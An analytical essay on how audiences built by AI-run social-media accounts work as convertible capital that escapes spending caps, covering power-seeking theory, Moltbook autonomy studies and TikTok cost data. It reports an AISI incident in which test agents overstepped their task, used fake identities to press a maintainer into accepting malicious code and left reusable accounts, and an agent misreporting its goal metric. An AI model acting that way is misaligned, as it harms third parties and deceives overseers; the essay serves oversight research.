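# AI-Run Social-Media Accounts: Valuing and Limiting the Audiences They Build

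## Why an audience is a resource, and how to assess one

An AI-run social-media account is one whose posts and replies an AI system mostly chooses and produces, whether or not a person approves them first. The system may be an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a posting interface. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the usual design, in which a person supplies an objective in ordinary language, a language model develops a plan, and software carries out the plan and updates it as results come in. The operator is the person or organisation that set up the system and can stop it.

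A follower is someone who has asked a platform to show them an account's posts. Most large platforms also have a recommendation feed, a stream of posts that an algorithm picks for each user, so people can see a post without ever having followed its author. Reach is the number of people or views that a post or account gets in a given period. An account's audience is the narrower group of people it can reach again, through follows, subscriptions or repeated recommendation.

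An audience is convertible capital, a resource that is not money but that its holder can later exchange for money or influence. This exchange is called conversion. A sponsor will pay to have a product put in front of an account's followers, and some followers will give money, sign a petition or vote a certain way when the account asks. Convertible capital matters for the control of AI agents because an obvious way to restrain an agent is a spending cap, a limit on how much money it may pay out, and an audience can grow a great deal without the agent paying out much.

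### Stock, flow and conversion

The number of followers an account has on a given day is a stock, and the views it gets in a month are a flow. Sales, gifts and votes are conversions, which involve a specific number of people at a specific time.

An account's follower count, its views and its ability to get people to act often don't match. An account can have a million followers who have mostly stopped opening the app. A new account with 300 followers can get five million views in a week because a feed picked up one video, then a month later be able to reach almost none of those viewers. Either account may fail completely when it tries to sell something. An assessor who values an account by its follower count alone has skipped measuring how many of those followers still see the posts and how many act on them.

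### What Bourdieu says about conversion

The idea that connections are a kind of capital owes much to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. *The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) treats capital as accumulated labour and divides it into three forms. Economic capital can be turned into money immediately and directly, while cultural capital, such as an education, and social capital can be turned into money only under certain conditions. Social capital consists of the resources that come with a durable network of mutual acquaintance and recognition.

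Pierre Bourdieu measures a person's social capital by the size of the network they can effectively mobilise and the capital that each member of it holds. A follower count is a rough proxy for the first and doesn't measure the second. For example, an account followed by ten thousand hospital purchasing managers shows the same follower count as one followed by ten thousand abandoned accounts.

Bourdieu's discussion of converting one form of capital into another is mostly about the work it takes. He uses labour-time as the common measure, counting both the time spent building the capital and the further time needed to convert it. A network needs what he calls "an unceasing effort of sociability". Its holder must build it well before needing it and maintain it as if for its own sake, because people do not feel gratitude to someone they have only just met who asks them for something.

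Some value is also lost in the conversion itself. Bourdieu argues that the better an exchange hides its economic side, the greater the risk of loss. A loan has a contract behind it, but a favour leaves a debt that nobody can enforce, and the person who did it risks ingratitude. A social-media account faces the same risk, because followers who have had a year of free jokes owe it nothing, and some will leave at the first advertisement.

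In Bourdieu's account, academic degrees partly escape this uncertainty because an institution certifies them, which helps set a rate of exchange between learning and wages. No institution certifies a following in that way. Even so, when too many people hold a degree, it is worth less than they expected when they enrolled. Followings could well lose value in the same way if AI systems make large ones common.

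Bourdieu was writing about people, who maintain their connections by spending hours of attention on them. An AI agent that answers replies through the night replaces many of those hours with computing time, though only measuring production costs can show how much cheaper that is. His definition also involves mutual acquaintance, which an account and its followers lack. *Celebrity capital* (Driessens, 2013) better describes what a following consists of, because it treats fame as a separate kind of capital, made of accumulated media visibility and convertible into economic or political capital. Bourdieu is still the better guide to what using a following requires.

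### A year under a spending cap

The ledger below is invented. An AI agent runs one account from January to December, and its operator caps its payments at $300 a month. The agent pays for model use, image generation and a scheduling tool. It spends at most $240 in any month, $60 under the cap.

| Entry (all figures invented) | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
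| Money paid out | $570 | $690 | $680 | $700 | Yes |
| Followers at the end of the quarter (stock) | 6,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 | 150,000 | No |
| Views during the quarter (flow) | 0.5 million | 2.4 million | 6.8 million | 5.1 million | No |
| Reposts swapped with other accounts | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | No |
| Sponsor's fee received (conversion) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $4,000 | No |
| Petition signatures after an appeal (conversion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | No |

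Over the year, the agent spends $2,640 of a permitted $3,600, and an operator who checks only the payments sees nothing unusual in any quarter. But the following grows to 25 times its March size, and in the last quarter a single sponsor pays more than the agent spent all year. Views fall in that quarter while followers more than double, which is a reason to record followers (a stock) and views (a flow) on separate lines.

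The cap still limits the agent's use of the sponsor's $4,000, since the agent can pay out no more than $300 of it in January. If the operator had capped *net* spending instead, the fee would have let the agent pay out $4,300 in the month it arrived. The larger gap is that the cap doesn't cover entries that involve no payment. The agent swapped reposts instead of buying advertisements, and the 1,500 signatures came from using influence, with no money involved.

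*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal identity and liability of AI agents, contains the reasoning that makes a spending cap attractive. It starts from the premise that any agent with goals needs resources, if only the computing power to run, and concludes that whoever controls those resources has leverage over what the agent does. This holds even if the agent doesn't care about its own survival or fear punishment. But the paper also counts rights and permissions as resources, so a cap on money gives leverage only to the extent that the agent is short of money, which it was not in the ledger.

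### Would an agent gather followers unprompted?

The argument that AI systems will seek resources goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which claims that sufficiently advanced systems will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be there unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. More resources help with almost any goal, so a system that picks its actions by how well they serve its goal will tend to pick ones that bring in resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess, which on this reasoning would still try to steal resources unless its designers took great care. By the same logic, an agent with an open-ended goal, such as promoting a cause indefinitely, would have reason to gather followers, because followers can supply money, help and publicity.

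Omohundro's own list of basic resources was physical: space, time, free energy and matter. The step from there to followers is an extension, though a fairly natural one, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes human cooperation among the resources that may serve an AI system's objective. The same analysis sets out when having more is guaranteed not to hurt. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, let Π₂ be a larger set that contains every plan in Π₁, and let V be the value of a plan for the agent's objective. Then

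best V in Π₂ ≥ best V in Π₁,

provided that the old plans keep their value and stay available at no extra cost. A following does not obviously meet that proviso. It takes work to keep up, and a large one may draw the attention of moderators, who can close off plans that a small account could have carried out in peace.

Philosophers have also questioned the general claim that power is useful for most goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. As Tarsney reads him, though, Gallow does not count the pursuit of power among the goals that most agents would share. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments about AI risk that rest on such shared goals. Tarsney finds some truth in the general claim, but he proves that an agent's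 options often cannot be ranked by power unless one already knows something about its goals. He argues that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

An account with 150,000 followers is very far from that. So the argument gives an assessor a reason to look for audience-building that nobody ordered, but little reason to presume it. The operator's instructions are better evidence. If the operator told the agent to grow the account, that explains the growth without a theory of drives.

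### The objection that nobody owns an audience

A harder problem with treating an audience as capital is that the holder does not own it. The platform can delete the account overnight, the audience drifts away if the posts stop, and platforms' terms often prohibit transferring the account.

After the satirical site The Onion bid for assets of Infowars, the website of the bankrupt broadcaster Alex Jones, X objected in court in November 2024 to any transfer of the associated accounts. According to The National Law Review, X argued that its terms make all accounts its "exclusive property" and that no sale could include them without its consent, which it withheld. X accepted that users own the content they post. The terms of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok similarly bar users from transferring or selling an account.

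According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Flexes Muscle to Stop Infowars’ X Account Sale to The Onion*, the trustee handling the sale answered that he was selling the estate's rights and interests in the account, not the account itself. X regarded that distinction as empty. In practice, accounts do change hands, often along with trademarks and domain names when a business is sold, as The National Law Review notes. The buyer takes the risk that the platform will treat the transfer as void.

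Bourdieu largely concedes that this resource decays when he refers to the unceasing effort it requires. Driessens adds that fame is fairly stable for a small top tier of celebrities, who can hold attention for decades, and much less stable for everyone else. Most AI-run accounts presumably fall in the second group.

This is a strong objection to valuing a following as if it were property, but it is weaker against the worry about control. X's claim to own an account does not stop whoever runs it from posting an appeal. If X later deletes the account, that does not return money already raised or reverse a vote the account helped to swing.

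The low cost of building an account also matters, because it can make even a short-lived account worth building. Suppose the account in the ledger earns $1,000 a month, costs $220 a month to keep up, and has a fixed chance *p* of being lost for good in any month. On average it then lasts 1/*p* months, so its expected future earnings are ($1,000 − $220)/*p*. That is $15,600 if *p* is 5 per cent and $1,560 if *p* is 50 per cent. Even without the first sponsor's fee, these earnings cover the $2,640 it cost to build the account as long as *p* stays below about 30 per cent. An account with a one-in-four chance of being lost every month would therefore still be worth building at this price, though it would be a very poor asset by ordinary standards.

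An assessor can judge whether an audience is worth anything by measuring its persistence, the risk of losing it, and the yield of past appeals. Persistence is measured by how far views per post fall after the account has been silent for a few weeks, and by what share of viewers come back through follows rather than a one-off recommendation. The risk of loss depends on how often the platform removes accounts of this kind and how many followers the account could still reach elsewhere, such as through a mailing list. The yield is the number of people who acted and the money received, less the cost of upkeep. If views collapse after two weeks of silence and no appeal has ever produced anything, the objection holds, and the account is closer to a rented billboard than to capital. An audience that returns and has acted when asked is capital for practical purposes, regardless of who owns it under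 the terms of service.

### The order of the assessment

An assessment starts with how the posting and replying are divided between an AI system and a person, because a popular account with a human author raises different questions. It then considers the size of the audience and the money and labour spent gaining it.

An audience is valuable for the money it brings in and the influence it gives. The money may come from advertisers, sponsors, subscribers, donors or the sale of the account. It may also come from a memecoin, a crypto token with no business behind it whose price depends on attention, as with the AI-run account Truth Terminal. Influence needs to be assessed separately because much of it never involves a payment.

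The next step is attribution, which means establishing which agent and which operator are behind the account. This can be slow, and the value of the audience helps determine how much effort is justified. The last step is to consider a limit. An audience cap restricts the followers or reach that one agent may hold across all its accounts, so nobody can apply a cap of any design without first knowing which accounts belong to the same agent.

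## Finding out how much of the account an AI runs

One person may write every post on an account and have a language model tidy the grammar, while another may give an agent a goal and not look at the account for a month. Followers can find it hard to tell these accounts apart. A platform's label for AI-made content isn't enough to distinguish them, because it describes how a picture or text was made, not who decided to post it.

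### A scale for accounts

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They range from an agent that helps on request while the user does the long-term planning to one that plans and acts alone while the user watches. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Knowing which model is behind an account therefore reveals little about how much of the account the model runs.

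Their labels don't transfer directly to social media. Their "operator" is a user who does most of the work, while the operator of an AI-run account may do almost none. Their "approver" steps in only when the agent gets stuck, which is much less work than signing off on every post. Four steps are enough for an account.

| How the account runs | What the operator can truthfully state | What the logs show | Posting rhythm | When the operator is away |
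|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person runs it with AI tools | Why they wrote each post | Requests for text or images, then human edits | Waking hours, unless the person schedules posts | Only scheduled posts appear, and replies stop |
| An AI drafts and a person approves each post | How many drafts they reject | Drafts, each with an approval or a rejection | Posts bunch around approval sessions, unless a queue spreads them out | Drafts pile up |
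| An AI posts and a person handles problems | Which problems reach them | Most posts have no approval entry | Any hour, with pauses after faults | Posting continues until something breaks |
| An AI chooses, posts and replies alone | The goal, but perhaps not last week's posts | A timer or an incoming message triggers each action | Any hour, steady or in bursts | Posting continues, with replies to new events |

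Even in the last row, a person set the goal and can switch the system off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, though its source for this is from 2025. An assessor should also rate posts and replies separately on the scale, since a person may write three posts a week while an agent answers two thousand comments on them.

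Operators' statements are the easiest evidence to get but the least reliable. An operator who is selling the novelty of a self-running AI has a reason to overstate its independence, and one who wants followers to believe in a human author has a reason to understate it. Operators can also make honest mistakes. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that run continuously. Its "heartbeat" is a timer that wakes the agent to work through a list of tasks without any message from its user. By default the chat window doesn't show this background work, so an operator may never see what the agent read or did.

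OpenClaw keeps a transcript of messages and tool use. Such logs are the best evidence available because they show what triggered each post. The operator usually holds them and could alter them, so an assessor should check a sample against the posts' public timestamps.

Another test is whether the account can answer a follower's question about that morning's news during a week when the operator can't reach it. An agent could do this, while a queue of scheduled posts would only publish what was already written. The test needs some care, because an operator who does none of the posting may still do the upkeep. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of deployed OpenClaw agents, found that most seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person who noticed a failure, restarted a job or triggered a heartbeat by hand. The agents also tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to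 act on their own.

### Posting times on Moltbook

An outsider often has no logs and doesn't know where the operator is, so the only evidence is the times of the posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to infer autonomy from those times alone. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and soon became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days and concluded that people had driven most of what made the forum famous.

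The method depends on the heartbeat. By Li's account, agents woke to check Moltbook at fixed intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person could prompt an agent to post at any moment. Regular gaps between posts should therefore point to an agent on its own schedule, and irregular gaps to human prompting. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

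Two invented accounts have five posts each, and so four intervals between posts. The first account's intervals are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, with a mean of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.71 hours, so the CoV is 0.18. The second account's intervals are 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 4.64 hours and the CoV is 1.16.

Li classifies an account with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, one above 1.0 as human-influenced and anything between as ambiguous. The first invented account would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced. The calculation leaves out comments, which agents may write in reaction to others, and intervals shorter than a second.

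Only 9,838 agents had the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3 per cent scored as autonomous, 29.9 per cent as ambiguous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. The other 82 per cent of agents had posted too little to classify, so the human-influenced group makes up just under 10 per cent of all the agents in the data. The 54.8 per cent figure is therefore easy to misquote as "most agents on Moltbook".

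Li then traced each of six viral themes to the first post with matching keywords, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Three began with irregular accounts. Li attributed a fourth, hostility to humans, to human prompting, mainly because its share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after an outage. A fifth echoed a topic that Moltbook's instructions had suggested to agents, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

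Promotional posts give an assessor a clue to an account's purpose but are a poor guide to who operates it from day to day. Promotional content rose from 20.1 per cent of posts before the outage to 28.0 per cent after it, and Li infers that operators with something to sell came back fastest. These percentages are rough, because the paper is inconsistent about whether a language model scored all the posts. A keyword test for promotional and similar language found no significant association with posting rhythm. Li concludes that an operator might have an agent advertise on a regular schedule, or prompt it now and then to post something with no commercial purpose. However, when posts were grouped by meaning, irregular accounts appeared more often in promotional and spam clusters.

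Li also measured reciprocity, the share of connections that run both ways, counting a connection from agent A to agent B if A commented on one of B's posts. Of 68,207 connections, 742 (1.09 per cent) were reciprocated, forming 371 pairs. Li puts the usual figure for human social networks at 20 to 30 per cent. The sample held only 11.6 per cent of the comments posted in the period, so it may have missed many return comments. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) gathered 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found reciprocity of 3.3 per cent, still far below human levels.

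Low reciprocity suggests that agents on Moltbook mostly responded to whatever appeared in their feeds and formed few relationships. It can't be used to identify AI-run accounts elsewhere, because a human celebrity with a million followers also rarely comments on those followers' posts. It also doesn't distinguish autonomous agents from prompted ones, since Li's network includes both.

Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of those Li collected for the first part of the study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to a single human controller, though their comments were more varied than the average account's, which Li admits is evidence against this.

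### What a scheduled person and an irregular agent would score

Li did not know for certain how any of the accounts were operated, so the main check on the method was an outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and every agent needed new login credentials when the site returned on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7 per cent had irregular posting rhythms, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to confirm that humans operated the irregular accounts.

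The check is weaker than it looks. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, an early return shows that the operator was paying attention, not that the operator wrote the posts. The paper contradicts that premise elsewhere, when it attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents that resumed before human operators did, with no manual reconfiguration. The outage's length is also uncertain, because Li calls it 44 hours but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

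Simple invented cases expose a more basic problem.

| Invented account | Who writes the posts | CoV | Reading under Li's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person queues a week of posts for 9 a.m. each day | Person | 0 | Autonomous |
| A person posts daily at 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. | Person | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| An agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time | AI | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
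| An agent wakes every four hours and publishes three posts a minute apart | AI | 1.40 | Human-influenced |

The third row follows from a general formula. Suppose an agent wakes every *T* hours without fail and posts on a random share *q* of those occasions. Its intervals then have a mean of *T*/*q* and a standard deviation of *T*√(1 − *q*)/*q*, so

CoV = √(1 − *q*).

The agent must post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. An agent that posts on one wake-up in ten scores 0.95, even if it wakes at perfectly regular intervals and nobody has intervened. The method therefore penalises agents for being selective about what they post.

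Real accounts behave in much the same way. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study, and 99 had irregular timing. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. The researchers set the threshold for "irregular" at 0.7 and also measured comments, so their test does not exactly repeat Li's. But the result shows that heavy automation can produce very uneven timing, because software often works in bursts and then stops.

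Routine maintenance also disrupts the timing of posts. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week. They restarted some sessions by hand after server trouble or platform limits, occasionally at a different frequency. Such restarts can make the timing look human-influenced even though nobody wrote or requested a particular post.

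Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, objects to Li's method on similar grounds and proposes that regular timing can settle the question, while irregular timing is only a piece of evidence. One of Lewis's examples is an agent called Dominus, which posted a 601-character comment just 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Dominus also appears to have written the post to which Li traces the consciousness theme, and which Li attributes to human prompting. Both findings can be true, because a person can dictate one post to an agent that writes everything else, so an account's overall timing reveals little about any single post.

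Lewis's rule also gives too much weight to regular posting. A post every hour on the hour for a week proves that software is publishing, but a person may have written all the posts in one afternoon. Fast posting doesn't prove that an AI is the author either. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) identifies two spam campaigns on Moltbook that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute, and notes that people could use a simple program to post in bulk through agent accounts. The best public evidence of an AI author is a stream of specific replies to new events, posted too quickly and at too many hours for one person to have written them. A large team of people could still produce that, which is one reason to ask for the logs.

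### Instruction or initiative

Who does the posting is a separate question from who wanted the audience. An agent may run an account entirely alone because its operator told it to gain as many followers as possible. The operator may instead have set some other goal, and the agent chose to build a following as a means to it. It's also possible that nothing in the agent's instructions called for an audience at all. Only this last case would show an agent seeking an audience fully on its own initiative.

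Fortune (2026) reported that users directed their agents to join Moltbook, where the agents appeared to seek each other's company, and typically gave them simple personality traits. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced much of the agents' later behavior to Moltbook's instruction files, which agents fetched every 30 minutes and carried out step by step. One file included the instruction "be the friend who shows up". Agents mostly ignored Moltbook's encouragement to upvote good posts until upvoting became a step in the checklist. An assessor therefore needs to read the platform's instructions to the agent as well as the operator's.

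The AI Village is a better example of an agent choosing to build an audience as a means to an end. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* describes how the website AI Digest gave four agents a computer each, a shared chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up a Twitter account and posted regular updates. According to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, the agents also tried to divide the social-media platforms among themselves. The stated goal didn't mention followers, but the agents had viewers who might help or hinder them, so a human may have prompted any given step.

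This is weak support for Omohundro's argument that agents will gather resources that serve their goals, since publicity is an obvious part of fundraising. The agents also sought audiences far from consistently. GPT-4.1 began to create a Twitter account and gave up. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of followers in 2025, while in the 2026 run GPT-5.4 had barely ten and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

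None of these cases shows an agent building a following without a reason from its operator or its goal. Convincing evidence would be a log of an agent opening accounts for a task that needs no publicity, or continuing to recruit followers after finishing its task.

The most serious recent case of unrequested social behaviour doesn't fill the gap. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge. In ten of them an agent went beyond its task on the open internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case an agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code,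 but a human maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete the challenge.

The agent used the fake identities to win one decision from one project, not to build an audience. They had almost no followers, and the agent could have persuaded the maintainer without any. The closest thing to a lasting resource was a set of accounts that one agent left behind with instructions for reuse, which later agents found and used.

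The incident makes it more plausible that an agent would choose a social tactic nobody had asked for, including building an audience if that would help. How much more plausible is uncertain, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route. AISI also can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

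### Two errors in classifying an account

One error is to call a human business an autonomous agent. Suppose an account shows AI-generated pictures and captions of a woman who doesn't exist, but a person picks the themes, sets the prices and decides which followers to answer. That account belongs in the first row of the scale. The "Emily Hart" account, an AI-generated persona with a person's business behind it, could easily be mistaken for one that an AI runs. An assessor who makes this mistake credits an AI system with commercial judgment it hasn't shown. They may also recommend limits on an agent when the person could carry on with another image generator.

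An account can be AI-run even if a human approves its posts. Suppose an agent drafts 40 posts a day, and its operator spends five minutes reviewing them, or seven and a half seconds per draft, and passes 38 unchanged. Feng and colleagues' definition would give this agent low autonomy, since it must consult a person before each post. But the AI system still chooses the subjects, wording and tone, so the account is AI-run. If the operator published only two of the 40 drafts, the selection would be a large part of the authorship, and the result would be much weaker evidence of what the agent could achieve alone. A person also filtered Truth Terminal's posts, but that alone doesn't show how much of the account the AI ran.

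An assessor should ask what share of drafts the operator rejects, how much they edit the drafts, and how long they spend on each decision. A trial can then test whether approval makes a difference. The operator saves every rejected draft for two weeks, and someone who doesn't know the decisions tries to sort the published posts from the rejected ones. If that person does no better than chance, the operator can still stop a post, but the approval step has little influence on what the account publishes.

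## Measuring the audience and what it cost to gain

AI tools have made posts cheap to produce, but that does not necessarily make followers cheap to gain. An assessor needs to know what each post cost, how many people it reached, and how many of the followers are real people who still see the account's posts. Detailed evidence on cost and reach comes from TikTok, which opens on a recommendation feed of short videos.

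### A month of watching TikTok accounts

In a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed several hundred "agentic AI accounts", their term for accounts that mass-produce posts with generative AI to test what a platform's algorithm will spread. They had introduced the term earlier that year in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), where they compared the strategy to brute force, or trying solutions at random until one works. Because a person may still run such an account, the report measures the audience that AI-made content can attract, which may be larger or smaller than the audience an AI agent could attract alone.

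To find the accounts, the researchers opened a new TikTok account and trained its feed. They first watched a few dozen AI-made posts from accounts they already knew. Then they scrolled through the feed, watching to the end anything that looked AI-made and skipping everything else within five seconds. They did this for two hours on each of three days in July and August 2025, then exported the viewing history and removed accounts that didn't post AI-made content, which left 383. From 13 August to 13 September, the researchers visited 354 of these daily in a browser and recorded data on the accounts and their videos. The other 29 dropped out, some because they had disappeared or changed names.

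This sample can't show what a typical AI-run account achieves, because it includes only accounts that TikTok had recommended at least once. TikTok also recommended more of whatever the researchers watched, which tilted the sample towards AI-made images of women, and working from Italy brought in more Italian content. For estimating cost, the most important gap is the accounts that were never recommended. Leaving them out probably makes views look cheaper than they would be for someone starting out.

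Of the accounts monitored, 65.1 per cent were created in 2025, so they were less than nine months old when the monitoring ended. The researchers found no posts that predated the AI-made content on 278 of the 354 accounts. That suggests most operators had started from nothing, although some may have bought an older account and deleted its history.

### Posting more and being seen more

During the month, 205 accounts posted at least once, 123 posted nothing, and 26 ended with fewer posts than they began with. The busiest account posted 374 times, or about 12 times a day, but only 61 accounts averaged more than one post a day. Stanusch and colleagues report that active accounts averaged one post a day, but their total of 9,898 posts for the month works out to about 1.6 a day per active account.

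Accounts that uploaded more tended to gain more followers, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation between activity and views was only 0.20. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, which is 32 per cent for uploads and followers gained and 4 per cent for activity and views.

The difference may arise because a single hit can bring millions of views to an account that posts little, while followers build up through repeated exposure. But operators also have more reason to post when their accounts are already growing. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and a few very large accounts could produce much of it. An assessor therefore can't conclude from the 0.57 that doubling the posts will double the growth.

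No account was among both the ten busiest and the ten most viewed. The busiest account's 374 posts averaged 23,411 views, or about 8.8 million in total, while the ten most viewed accounts each had between 14.2 million and 98.1 million views in the month. Half of the ten busiest accounts posted sexualised images of women or girls, often in near-identical clips. None of the ten most viewed accounts specialised in this, and their videos were more often of toddlers, animals or sensational stories.

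The table of most viewed accounts lists one with 19.3 million views in the month but no video with more than 10,000. Reaching that total would take over 1,900 videos, so either older posts that the table doesn't count were still drawing viewers or the row contains an error. If older posts were responsible, an account can still have a large reach after it has stopped posting, and its recent output would be a poor measure of that reach.

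Fifty-one accounts lost followers during the month, including ten that kept posting. Nineteen of the 51 lost more than 100 each. People rarely have reason to unfollow an account that has stopped posting, since it no longer appears in their feed. Stanusch and colleagues therefore suspect that some of the larger losses occurred because TikTok removed fake followers.

### Two totals that do not belong to one month

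The study's best-known figures are 4.5 billion views and 43,798 posts. In the results section of the full report, the researchers give 43,798 as the total for the accounts and count 9,898 posts in the monitoring period. In the report's summary, however, they describe all 43,798 as uploads from that period. The project page, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), can also make both figures look like a month's activity, because it describes an analysis of 354 accounts "over one month" and then lists the two totals (the posts as "over 43,000").

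The results section is much more plausible, because if the accounts had uploaded 43,798 posts in 31 days, they would have averaged four a day each, even counting the 123 accounts that posted nothing.

The 354 accounts are very unlikely to have received 4.5 billion views in one month. The ten most viewed accounts had about 346 million views between them that month, so the other 344 would have needed an average of 12.1 million each. That is close to the figure for the tenth-place account, and more than a third of the accounts were inactive. The totals for posts and views almost certainly cover the accounts' whole lifetimes, and treating the posts as one month's work overstates the posting rate more than fourfold.

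### What a thousand views cost

To estimate production costs, Stanusch and colleagues compared the prices of video-generation models in autumn 2025, which ranged from $0.08 a second for a fast model from Alibaba to $0.40 a second for Google's Veo 3. They estimated that generating the 10,289 videos whose lengths fell into clear categories would have cost between $8,100 and $25,800, or about $0.79 to $2.51 a video. Estimated spending per account ranged from $1 to $1,237.

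Dividing 4.5 billion views by 43,798 posts gives an average of about 103,000 views a post. The cost of reach is then

cost per 1,000 views = 1,000 × cost per post ÷ average views per post.

The table applies the same two production costs to four levels of success. The last three rows show accounts from the list of the ten busiest.

| Average views per post | Cost per 1,000 views at $0.79 a post | Cost per 1,000 views at $2.51 a post |
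|---|---|---|
| About 103,000 (all posts in the study) | $0.008 | $0.024 |
| 70,474 (highest of the ten busiest accounts) | $0.011 | $0.036 |
| 915 | $0.86 | $2.74 |
| 774 (lowest of the ten busiest accounts) | $1.02 | $3.24 |

For the account that averaged 915 views per post, each view cost about 112 times the study average. At that rate, a million views would take nearly 1,100 posts and cost between $860 and $2,740. Many people could still afford that, but it is hard to call the cost negligible.

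The average of 103,000 is also a poor forecast for a new account. None of the ten busiest accounts matched it. Older posts had longer to collect views, which may explain part of the gap. A few hits also pull the average up. On the account that averaged 70,474 views, only 38 of 144 posts passed 10,000.

The calculation takes its costs from 10,289 videos, most of them probably short, and its views from all 43,798 posts, some of which were much longer. At the same prices, a one-minute video costs between $4.80 and $24 to generate, and only videos of at least a minute qualify for TikTok's main scheme for paying creators. If the longer videos drew a large share of the views, the figures in the table's first row are too low.

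Failed attempts and labour are missing as well. Suppose an operator uses a model priced at $0.15 per second of video, makes four versions of an eight-second clip to get one worth posting, and spends ten minutes choosing, captioning and uploading it. If the operator's time is valued at $15 an hour, the post costs $4.80 for generation and $2.50 for labour, or $7.30 in total. Generating only the published clip would cost $1.20. The full cost per thousand views is $7.98 if the post gets 915 views and about seven cents if it gets 103,000.

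An assessor working in late 2026 should replace the prices of autumn 2025 with current ones. If generation became 90 per cent cheaper, the post in the example would cost $2.98, only 59 per cent less, because the labour would cost the same. An AI agent could do that labour, but the total should then include the agent's running costs. When the study came out, Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora let people generate videos for free, though Stanusch and colleagues expected charges to follow. A free video would not count towards a cap on an agent's spending.

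None of this gives the cost of a follower. At the start of the monitoring, 129 of the 354 accounts had more than 10,000 followers. If one of them had exactly 10,000 and had spent $1,237, the study's highest estimate, each follower would have cost about 12 cents in video generation. That supports the claim that followers are very cheap for accounts that succeed. But the other 225 accounts had not passed 10,000, even though the sample was drawn from the recommendation feed. By mid-November, 68 of the original 383 accounts were also inaccessible. If an operator loses three accounts before one succeeds, the cost of that account's followers should include the spending on all four.

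### AI agents looking for readers

The AI Village is a different test because its agents do the posting and say openly that they are AIs. On 17 November 2025 the organisers told each agent to start a blog on Substack, a newsletter platform, and find an audience. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025) summarises what followed, though a language model wrote the summary and it may contain errors.

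Most of the agents first had trouble logging in, partly because of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Seven had published a first post by the evening. Some then tried to attract readers by commenting on other people's data blogs, where they ran into more login requirements, paywalls and closed comment sections. They counted 50 successful placements, which measures their output, not their readership. Several agents later left their blogs for days to help another agent repair a piece of software. The blogs did attract human readers, a few of whom discussed consciousness with the agents at length.

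Claude Opus 4.5 joined the Village near the end of the goal and immediately started its own newsletter. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a profile written by another AI model, the newsletter had about 2,100 subscribers by November 2026, after some 69 posts. Opus had also liked more than 5,000 posts. Gaining subscribers later became its assigned goal, but it forgot this until an organiser reminded it in June. In November it admitted that it had kept reporting views, which are a flow, when the goal was subscribers, which are a stock.

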